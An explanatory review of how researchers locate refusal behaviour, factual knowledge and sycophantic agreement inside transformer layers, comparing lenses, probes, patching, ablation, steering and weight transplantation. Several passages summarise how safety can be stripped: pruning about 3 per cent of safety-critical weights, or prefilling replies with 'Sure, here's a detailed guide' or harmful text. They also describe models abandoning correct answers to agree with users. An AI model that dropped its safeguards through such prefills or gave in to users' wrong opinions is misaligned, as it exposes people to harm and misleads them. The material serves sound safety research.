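# Where language models keep refusals and facts: the depth of safety alignment compared with factual knowledge

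## Transformer layers and the meanings of depth

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything that comes before it. Developers train it in two broad steps. In the first, the network learns grammar, facts and much else from a very large body of text. In the second, it learns to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Researchers who study the insides of these models want to know which parts of the network hold the results of each step. A fact about a city might occupy one region, and the habit of refusing to help a burglar another. They also want to know what happens inside a model when a user's mistaken opinion pulls it away from an answer that it can give correctly. These questions matter to safety researchers because a refusal that depends on a small part of the network may be easy to remove.

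Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar steps called layers. "Depth" sometimes means a position in that stack but often means something else, so two studies can both report that refusal is "shallow" while measuring quite different things.

### How a token passes through the layers

The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Much later work builds on the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, up through the stack. A layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. It does so in two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information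 from one token position to another. The MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron") then transforms the vector at each position separately. At every position, then:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

With $h$ for the residual stream, $a$ for the attention output and $m$ for the MLP output, the sum that Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) set out in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* becomes, for layer $\ell$,

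$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

The attention output depends on the old vectors at this position and all earlier ones. The MLP output depends only on this position, after the attention output has gone in. Since every layer adds, the vector after the last layer $L$ is simply the starting vector plus everything that the layers contributed:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

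Elhage and colleagues point out that information persists in the residual stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. Finding a fact in the vector at layer 20 therefore shows that it was added at layer 20 or earlier, but not exactly where.

To predict the next token, the model takes the final vector at the last position, rescales it (layer normalisation, LN) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that holds one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, the logits, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

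$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L), \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the process again. Every token of a reply, including the first, therefore goes through every layer. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in several of the experiments, has 32.

### Facts, refusals and giving in to the user

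Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the network's weights, the numbers stored in it, are adjusted to predict the next token in arbitrary text. This produces a base model, and all later training is called post-training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as supervised fine-tuning on example instructions paired with responses, followed by preference alignment on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Some developers add further stages. A post-trained model normally has the same layers as its base model and differs only in its weights, so researchers can compare the two layer by layer.

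In most of these experiments, factual knowledge has a rather narrow meaning. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (Paris, is located in, France) and checks whether the model completes a sentence with the right object. A typical prompt, from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026), is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and the right continuation is "German". Other researchers instead have the model label statements as true or false, as *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) does with "The city of New York is in the United States". Labelling a statement requires the model to judge it as well as recall the fact, so the two tasks may use different layers.

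Refusal means declining a request on safety grounds. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, which replies "I cannot fulfill your request" when a user asks for "detailed instructions on how to break into someone's house". *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) uses a narrower definition. It counts only explicit rejections that respond to the harmful or unethical implications of the request, which excludes evasive answers that happen to be harmless. It also states the usual view that pre-training provides broad capabilities and post-training largely shapes whether and when a model refuses.

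Sycophantic agreement means giving up a correct answer because the user states a wrong one or merely expresses doubt. Suppose a model is asked which planet is nearest the Sun, with Mercury as option A and Venus as option B. It agrees sycophantically if it picks A when asked plainly but B when the user first writes "I believe the right answer is B". *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this format with exam questions, but its sycophancy rate counts every agreement with the wrong option, including on questions the model would have got wrong anyway. Yang and colleagues stay closer to the definition by tracking switches from a correct first answer to an incorrect second one.

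Sycophancy also fits poorly with the idea that models learn facts in pre-training and how to behave in post-training. Yang and colleagues argued with three families of open models about maths and medical questions. The base models already switched from correct to incorrect answers 59 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 43 to 68 per cent for the post-trained models. The base figures are rough, because base models often ramble instead of answering and the researchers had to discard those outputs, but they make it hard to treat sycophancy as purely a product of preference training.

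### Token depth, layer depth and concentration

Token depth is how far into a reply, counted in tokens, the effect of safety training reaches. Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the reply, just enough to produce a basic refusal. A model aligned this way is much more likely to help with a harmful request if someone makes its reply begin with "Sure, here's a detailed guide".

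Layer depth refers to the layers at which the model computes a behaviour, or at which an experimenter can change it. Because models differ in their number of layers, researchers often convert a layer number into relative depth by dividing it by the total, so that 0 lies at the input and 1 at the output. Zong and colleagues copied weights from safety-trained models into matched models without that training, one with 28 layers and one with 32. When they copied the MLP weights of four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals in both models. Zong and colleagues call this position, roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, "mid-network", though other researchers might well call it early.

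Relative depth, too, allows only rough comparisons between models. Lombardo and colleagues tracked how the next-token prediction forms in eight models from two families and divided the layers into three phases, which took up about 20, 59 and 21 per cent of the layers on average. In larger models, the middle phase grew while the opening and closing phases kept nearly the same number of layers. A closing phase of six layers, for example, would fill the last quarter of a 24-layer model but the last tenth of a 60-layer one. A finding at relative depth 0.8 would then fall inside the closing phase in the small model and well before it in the large one.

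A behaviour is concentrated to the extent that it depends on a small share of the model's components. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei and colleagues (2024) estimated that the regions critical for safety in Llama-2 chat models make up about 3 per cent of the weights, or 2.5 per cent of the ranks (the independent directions along which a weight matrix acts). Removing those regions destroyed the models' safety and left their general usefulness intact. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of concentration: safety may depend on few neurons, and it may also occupy few dimensions of the space of internal vectors.

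None of these quantities determines the others, as refusal in the Llama models illustrates. Safety training in Llama-2-7B-Chat is shallow along the text, since most of its effect falls on the first few tokens of the reply. In a safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP weights that best transfer refusal have eight layers beneath them. These results come from different generations of Llama, but both could hold in a single model. The model uses all its layers to produce even the opening "I" of "I cannot", so a behaviour confined to that token could depend on any of them. Likewise, 3 per cent of the weights could all be in one layer or be spread across the whole stack.

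### Storage, recall and output

Even when depth is measured in layers, the location of a fact can mean where it is stored, where it is recalled, or where it becomes visible in the output. Before the prompt about Angela Merkel runs, the link between her and German is stored only in the weights, which are the same for every prompt. Recall happens when the prompt runs and some layers bring the link into the residual stream at certain positions. The recalled link exists only in the activations, the vectors that the network computes for this one input. The fact becomes visible in the output once "German" has the highest final probability.

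Hochman and colleagues summarise the standard account of how a model recalls a fact about a person. Early attention layers gather the parts of the name at its last token, and early MLP layers then add various attributes of the person at that position. Finally, the vector at the end of the prompt, which by now carries information about the relation, extracts the attribute that the sentence needs. Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested whether the second step matters by replacing the subject's vectors with versions from earlier layers. Successful extraction fell by up to half, which shows that the attribute was not simply present from the beginning. Hochman and colleagues object, though, that nobody has defined "retrieval" well. It could mean a gradual build-up over many layers or the single point at which the vector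 contains enough information to yield the right answer, and the two definitions can give different layer numbers for the same fact.

The difference between where a model stores a fact and where it recalls it has surprised researchers. Hase and colleagues found that in GPT-J, an older open model with 28 layers, knowing which layers' activations contained a fact was almost no help in choosing which layer's weights to edit to change it.

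A second gap lies between recall and output. Lombardo and colleagues read the vectors at each layer with the model's own final readout, and again after applying a correction trained for that layer. With the correction, the token that the model would eventually predict was already the top candidate after the first layer at between a fifth and a third of positions. With the model's own readout, it ranked first about 1 per cent of the time in the early layers, 3 to 10 per cent in the middle and 30 to 50 per cent near the end. Information can therefore be present many layers before the output stage can use it. Some of the early matches probably reflect common word pairs rather than recalled facts. Elhage and colleagues note that even a transformer without any layers can learn that "Barack" often precedes "Obama", and ordinary text is full of such pairs.

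The output can also fail to show a fact that the model encodes. *From Storage to Access* (2026) states that a model's most probable answer gives only a lower bound on what the model encodes. This matters for sycophancy because a wrong answer under pressure is equally consistent with a model that never recalled the right answer and one that recalled it but ranked the user's answer higher.

### The three claims

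Three claims about depth recur in this literature.

Hase and colleagues trace the claim that facts sit in the middle of the network to Kevin Meng and colleagues, who located factual information in mid-layer MLP weights. "Middle" is used loosely here, since the editing methods that grew out of that work change layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, a relative depth of about 0.14 to 0.32.

**Refusal is shallower than facts.** Behind this stands an older idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) examine it in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*: pre-training gives a model nearly everything that it knows and can do, and the later training shows it what form its answers to people should take. They show that its supporters have meant at least three things by "superficial", namely that a model needs few examples to adapt to a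 task, that few of its parameters need to change, or that a good prompt is enough with no change to the weights. They propose to measure all of these on one scale, as the length of the shortest program $P$ that brings a model with weights $\theta$ up to a performance $\delta$ on a task $T$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

For some tasks a program of 151 kilobytes sufficed. Nothing in this formula refers to a layer.

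*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) attributes much, but not all, of alignment to superficial changes, especially in safety and detoxification. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a "shallow alignment hypothesis" that some post-training changes refusal more readily than it changes knowledge and reasoning. The survey also warns that finding refusal in a particular place does not show that safety is merely an added filter.

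Turning any of this into a claim about layers requires a further step, and the word "shallower" is ambiguous about direction. A shallow layer usually means one near the input, but someone who pictures refusal as a coat of paint over a finished model would look for it near the output, at a large relative depth.

Wang and colleagues concluded that a user's opinion overrides learned knowledge in the later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B they put the turning point at about layer 19 of 32, or 0.59 of the model's depth, with the largest changes in the internal representation following around layer 23. In their layer-by-layer scores, the model never formed a strong preference for the right answer when the prompt included the user's opinion. "Override" may therefore not be quite accurate, since it suggests that the model first settles on the right answer and then drops it.

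## Interpretability methods and what each can show about depth

The two layer numbers for sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B differ because the researchers tracked two different quantities. Many disagreements about depth arise for the same reason. Some methods only read the vectors that a model computes, which can show where information is present. Others change a vector or a weight and check whether the output changes, to test whether the model uses that information.

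### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's final readout too early. Normally only the vector after the last layer goes through layer normalisation and the matrix $W_U$. The lens sends the vector from a middle layer $\ell$ through the same two operations:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers repeat this at each layer to find where the model's final answer becomes the highest-scoring token. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit the method to a 2020 blog post about GPT-2. They note that every later layer adds to the vector, so reading $h_\ell$ directly amounts to setting those additions to zero.

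The lens therefore shows only the layer from which the answer is in the form that the output stage uses. The answer may already be determined in earlier layers, in some other form. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the prompt contained a user's wrong opinion, the lens showed all four answer options near chance up to layer 16, but replacing the vector at the last token position began to change the answer from about layer 12. Something written into that vector between those layers affected the answer, but the lens could not detect it.

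The lens barely works in some models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens is also biased toward certain tokens. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution over the vocabulary differed from the model's real one by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed from each other by less than 0.01 bits.

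The tuned lens is their repair. For each layer they train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ that translate the middle vector into the form that the final layer expects:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only the translator, until the translator's output distribution is as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct answer, training does not push the translator to learn facts that the model lacks. A trained lens also works well on fine-tuned versions of the model, which helps in comparing a model before and after safety training. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B did nearly as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model built from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. The transferred lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse on general text,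 and not significantly different on a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm.

However, a tuned lens shows the layer from which a trained map can predict the final answer, which can be far earlier than the layer at which the model has put the answer into output form. At many positions, for example, Lombardo and colleagues' corrected readout found the eventual token after the first layer. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, used the tuned lens to study sycophancy because middle-layer features often lie in a different subspace from the final ones. That choice is sensible, but it means their layer numbers aren't comparable with logit-lens numbers from other sycophancy studies.

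### Linear probes and difference-in-means directions

Both lenses can only report on tokens. A property such as "this request is harmful" need not correspond to any particular token, so researchers train a probe for it. They collect the vectors at layer $\ell$ for a few hundred harmful and a few hundred harmless requests and fit weights $w_\ell$ and a constant $c_\ell$ so that

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + c_\ell)$$

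where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then test the probe on requests that it has not seen. One probe per layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth, which shows where the property is linearly readable.

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The classes became easier to separate at every deeper layer, which they attributed to training, because it forces the last layer to make the classes separable. A peak in probe accuracy near the end of a network may therefore be weak evidence of where the network computes the distinction.

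The first layer where a probe reaches high accuracy can be less informative than it seems, because it is sometimes the model's first layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes separated navigation puzzles from Boolean expressions in Chameleon-7B with ceiling accuracy at every layer, although interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. The two tasks share very little vocabulary, so even the earliest vectors would be expected to distinguish them.

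A common safeguard is to train the same probe on shuffled labels, as Chen and colleagues did, and count only the accuracy above that baseline. This detects a probe that merely fits noise, but not one that decodes real information the model does not use.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how far the features a probe uses differ from those the model uses to answer. They took a probe for true and false statements at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. With a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of many separate features, they ranked the features both by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's own True/False answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing the features common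 to both flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the shared features flipped 12 per cent and the probe-only features 8.5 per cent. The probe-only features therefore have some effect, but the model barely relied on much of what the probe weighted heavily.

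A probe curve can miss layers that affect a model's output as well as flag layers that do not. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the vectors at the objects' positions altered the model's count, even though probes could barely decode the count there. In the final layers, probes decoded the count easily, but changing the vectors did not alter it.

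A difference-in-means direction needs no training. Researchers average the vectors at a layer over each group of prompts and subtract:

$$d_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{harmless}}$$

With these two groups, the result is the refusal direction. Projecting a new vector onto $d_\ell$ shows which group it resembles, and the size of the separation at each layer shows where the groups become distinct. The direction can also be used in interventions. Its weakness is that it includes every average difference between the two groups. If the harmful prompts happen to be longer or use more violent vocabulary, the direction also reflects those differences.

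The direction can also understate how well a layer separates concepts. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied five emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts text, sound and images. Assigning each input to the emotion with the nearest average vector was right only 24 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, because one or two large shared axes dominated all the averages. After the researchers rescaled and decorrelated the vectors, the same method was right more than 90 per cent of the time. A weak separation at some layer may therefore reflect the measurement method rather than the layer.

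### Activation patching

Patching tests whether a model uses the information in a vector. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, credit its use in language models to a 2020 study of gender bias by Jesse Vig and colleagues and to work on facts by Kevin Meng and colleagues. Patching takes three runs. In a common example, which *PatchLens* (2026) uses to explain the method to non-experts, the model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" while the software saves the internal vectors. In the second run, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one vector with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the inserted vector carried information that distinguishes the two prompts, in a form the rest of the model can use.

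For sycophancy, the plain run contains only the question and the target run adds the user's wrong opinion. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the originally correct answer minus the logit of the changed answer. The normalised patching effect, in the form that Chen and colleagues use, is

$$E = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the plain answer. Take the planet question, with Mercury as option A and Venus as option B. Suppose A leads B by 4 in the plain run and trails by 2 once the user has argued for B, and that a patch brings A back to a lead of 1:

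$$E = \frac{1 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5$$

Half the effect is restored, but the model already answers A again because A leads B by 1. Counting only correct answers would therefore show a complete recovery. With A and B as the only options, the probability of A would rise from 0.12 to 0.73 out of a possible 0.98, and applying the same formula to probabilities would give a recovery of 0.71. The choice of measure affects conclusions about depth because a count of correct answers jumps at whichever layer pushes the difference past zero, even if many layers contributed.

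Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most, partly because each component's contribution adds to it roughly linearly. They also warn that a patch can improve the score merely by damaging the model. In the planet example, a patch that made A and B equally likely would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.33 without restoring any knowledge of Mercury.

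Patching the whole residual stream at the last token position, one layer at a time, creates a more awkward problem for questions of depth, because the effect must rise from 0 at the bottom layer to 1 at the top. At the bottom, both prompts end in the same token, so the two vectors are nearly identical and swapping them has almost no effect. At the top, only the readout remains after the patch, so the output must match that of the plain run. In between, attention heads in the remaining layers can weaken the patch's effect by fetching the user's opinion from earlier positions, which the patch left unchanged. A high score at layer 28 is therefore no evidence that layer 28 does anything. The layers where the curve rises are more informative, but they show where the relevant information reaches the last position, not where the model first computed it.

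Patching the output of a single head or MLP, instead of the whole running vector, gives a more precise location but does not fully isolate that component's role, because a late component's output already reflects the work of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 recognises the pair. If researchers copy activations from this run into a run on random words, only the neuron restores "Prize", since its output already includes what the head did. If they copy activations from the random words into the good run, corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. The first test shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and the second shows what is necessary to maintain it. A researcher who ran only the first would attribute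 the whole behaviour to layer 1.

The choice of second prompt also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda repeated a factual experiment on GPT-2 XL in which they corrupted the subject with heavy random noise, then restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. This gave a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead substituted a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak no longer stood out. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with the substitution. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur in normal use, but they do not claim that the noise-based results are illusory. Even a clean patching result describes only activations during one run, and Hase and colleagues found in GPT-J that such results are poor predictors of which weights to edit.

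### Head ablation and compensation

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much performance drops. Researchers can replace an attention head's output with zeros, with its average over many texts, or with its output on an unrelated text. Since each head belongs to a known layer, a large drop shows that the output depends on something in that layer. Removing heads one after another also shows how concentrated a function is among them, and Chen and colleagues used this to check that a few early heads carry the user's opinion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

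Ablation is less precise than patching. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the prompt about the Colosseum also contains the information that the text is in English and concerns a location, and ablation can disrupt how the model processes any of this. Patching from a well-chosen second prompt isolates the landmark.

Ablation can also understate a component's role, because others make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. If nothing compensated, removing the head would lower the logit by about that amount, so they define

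$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, this gives $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Measuring only the drop would understate the head's contribution by more than half.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so that removing the head improved the prediction. Some of the repair occurs without another component compensating, because removing a head tends to shrink the final vector and layer normalisation then scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda tentatively estimate that this rescaling accounts for about 30 per cent of the repair.

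*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the compensation for three ablated heads in GPT-2 Small to two later heads that normally suppress the answer. The model seems to recover partly because these two heads suppress the answer less after the ablation. A small drop in performance after ablation does not show that a head or its layer is unimportant. When two heads back each other up, removing either one alone may have little effect, even if removing both has a large one.

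### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction to the vectors while the model runs, often a difference in means or the weights of a probe. With $v_\ell$ as a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ as the dose, the version in Wang and colleagues' emotion study is

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\,\lVert h_\ell \rVert\, v_\ell$$

Multiplying by the length of the current vector, $\lVert h_\ell \rVert$, keeps the push proportionate at every layer, so that no layer appears more effective merely because its vectors are smaller. The control is a random direction of the same length.

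The method shows at which layers shifting activations along this direction can change the output, but not whether the model normally does the corresponding computation at those layers. A direction injected at layer 5 may stay unused in the residual stream until a component at layer 20 reads it, or it may produce the behaviour through a mechanism that the model never uses without the intervention.

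A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the steering had an internal effect that faded within a few layers, while steering a range of layers produced an effect that lasted to the output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a probe that recovered the truth of a statement perfectly, although weak steering along its direction, up to 8.6 per cent of the typical vector length, had no consistent effect. The model answered none of those trials truthfully before steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase in truthful answers, and the result is not clear evidence that the model holds information it does not use.

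### Weight transplantation

Patching, ablation and steering all alter single runs and leave the model as it was. Transplantation builds a new model. Researchers take a base model and its post-trained version, choose a set of layers $S$, and combine their weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_\ell^{\text{hybrid}} = \begin{cases} \theta_\ell^{\text{post}} & \text{if } \ell \in S \\ \theta_\ell^{\text{base}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

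Researchers can copy whole layers from one model into another, or only the MLP weights, as Zong and colleagues did. They then give the hybrid model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. Of these methods, this one comes closest to showing where training stored a change.

Model stitching, an older and related method, joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. Belrose and colleagues trace it to Lenc and Vedaldi (2015). Independently trained networks need a trained map between the joined layers. A base model and its post-trained version usually don't, because the post-trained version starts from the base model's weights. A tuned lens also transfers easily from LLaMA to Vicuna, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves the internal format largely intact.

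Transplantation locates the change that training made, not the whole mechanism behind the behaviour. Suppose the base model's upper layers can already produce a polite refusal, and safety training only changes layer 10 so that it triggers them. Transplantation would identify layer 10, even though a refusal also needs the layers above it.

The copied layers also have to work with layers they were not trained alongside. If new weights at layer 10 rely on new weights at layer 20, they will look useless when copied alone, so the result can depend on how many layers are copied at once. Putting base weights into the post-trained model tests whether the changes at those layers are necessary. This test can identify different layers, for the same reason that the two directions of patching can give different results.

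### One behaviour at three depths

A hypothetical 32-layer model answers A by default and B when the user favours B. At layer 6, an attention head copies the user's choice to the last token position, but no later component uses this copy. At layers 14 and 17, two other heads copy the choice from the user's sentence to the same position, but encode it differently. Each of these two heads accounts for half of the shift from A to B. At layer 20, the model uses this second encoding to select an answer, and by layer 24 the MLPs have turned the selection into a direction that $W_U$ converts into "B".

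Three research groups now measure the depth of this model's sycophancy at the last position.

| Method | First layer with a result | Relative depth | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the user's choice | 6 | 0.19 | The choice becomes readable |
| Patching the whole vector | 14 | 0.44 | The choice begins to affect the answer |
| Logit lens | 24 | 0.75 | B overtakes A in output form |

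The effect of a patch depends on where it falls relative to the two heads. A patch before layer 14 has no effect, because both heads read the user's choice after that point. A patch at layers 14 to 16 removes the first head's contribution but leaves the second's, so with the numbers from the planet question the difference is 1 and the effect is 0.5. From layer 17 on the effect is 1, even at layer 30, where this model does no relevant computation.

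Other experiments would give more answers about depth. If the group patched the user's sentence instead of the last position, the curve would be reversed, starting at 1 and falling to 0 once both heads had read from the sentence. Steering the plain prompt with the code for "B" could work at any layer before 20, if the layers in between did not change the code.

Two studies using different methods could thus report that sycophancy arises at layer 6 and at layer 24 of the same model, and both be right. Similarly, if one study finds refusal early with a probe and another finds facts late with a lens, the difference in depth might come entirely from the methods. A comparison therefore needs the same method at the same token position, and ideally the same model.

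Real models behave similarly. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Wang and colleagues found that steering towards an emotion worked best at around layers 18 to 20. The probe reached 95 per cent of its maximum accuracy at layer 20 but did not peak until layer 27, where steering towards joy had no more effect than steering in a random direction. The logit lens first placed the emotion word among the top fifty tokens at layer 23. The study's headline 26-fold difference in steering effect compares injection at four layers with injection at one. The ratio was about seven when both injections used a single layer, though its denominator was very small and uncertain.

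In the other two models they tested, steering peaked at relative depths of 0.48 and 0.54, and the probes peaked at 0.81 and 0.29, respectively. The best layer for probing came after the best layer for steering in the first model and before it in the second, so it seems that no fixed correction can convert the depth where probes peak into the depth where steering peaks.

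## Output comparisons: how far into a reply safety training reaches

Qi and colleagues claim that safety alignment is only "a few tokens deep", and many later papers start from this claim. Their evidence comes only from model outputs: they gave a base model and its safety-trained version the same text and compared the probabilities each assigned to the next token.

### Divergence at each position of the reply

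The measure they used is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a request $x$ and a fixed reply $y$. At position $k$, both models receive the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the reply, and the divergence compares their distributions over the next token $v$:

$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\ln \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

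The result is 0 when the two distributions match. It grows when the aligned model gives high probability to tokens that were unlikely under the base model.

Imagine a harmful request and a reply that begins "Sure here", with only two possible tokens at each position:

| Position | Reply so far | Possible tokens | Aligned model | Base model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | "I" / "Sure" | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 1.48 |
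| 2 | "Sure" | "here" / "but" | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.01 |

The first value comes from

$$D_1 = 0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.20} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.80} \approx 1.48$$

Safety training has made "I" almost certain to be the first word of the reply. But if the reply starts with "Sure" instead, the models with and without safety training continue it in almost the same way.

The choice of reply affects what the comparison shows. Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests and had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write harmful answers to them. At position 20, their curve therefore shows how the models differ after nineteen tokens of a harmful answer. A low value there is a bad sign, because the aligned model is hardly more likely to stop than the base model. If the fixed reply had been a refusal, a low value would only have meant that both models can complete one.

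For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 further in.

A second experiment by Qi and colleagues tested how much an opening phrase alone affects the rest of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base models start with one such phrase, "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. Neither base model had gone through safety training, but people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to comply, and pre-training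 is enough for a model to learn that pattern. Safety training could therefore get most of its visible effect by changing only the opening words.

Conversely, when Qi and colleagues started aligned models' replies with harmful text, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as they lengthened that text.

KL divergence counts every change in the output, including changes unrelated to safety. Bach and colleagues listed the "base-favored tokens", those to which the base model gave more probability than the aligned model did, and treated them as signs of incomplete safety training. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. But probabilities sum to one, so whenever two distributions differ, each must give some tokens more probability than the other does. They also counted more such tokens at the start of replies to harmful requests (about 45) than from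 position 15 onwards (about 35), although training supposedly worked best at the start. They attribute the early ones to a contest between old and new preferences and the late ones to neglect, but the count alone cannot distinguish the two. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so part of the difference may come from the change of version.

In a more informative follow-up experiment, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favored more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the gap between the two. This in effect exaggerated the changes from safety training as the aligned model wrote. The success rate of one attack fell from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent, while most general benchmark scores moved by a point or two at most. The small differences late in a reply therefore seem to favor safer replies, so safety training has a weak effect there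 rather than none.

### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues point to the training material. People who write example refusals don't normally begin with half a harmful answer, so supervised fine-tuning contains almost no examples of stopping midway. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training doesn't penalise what it would have written after one.

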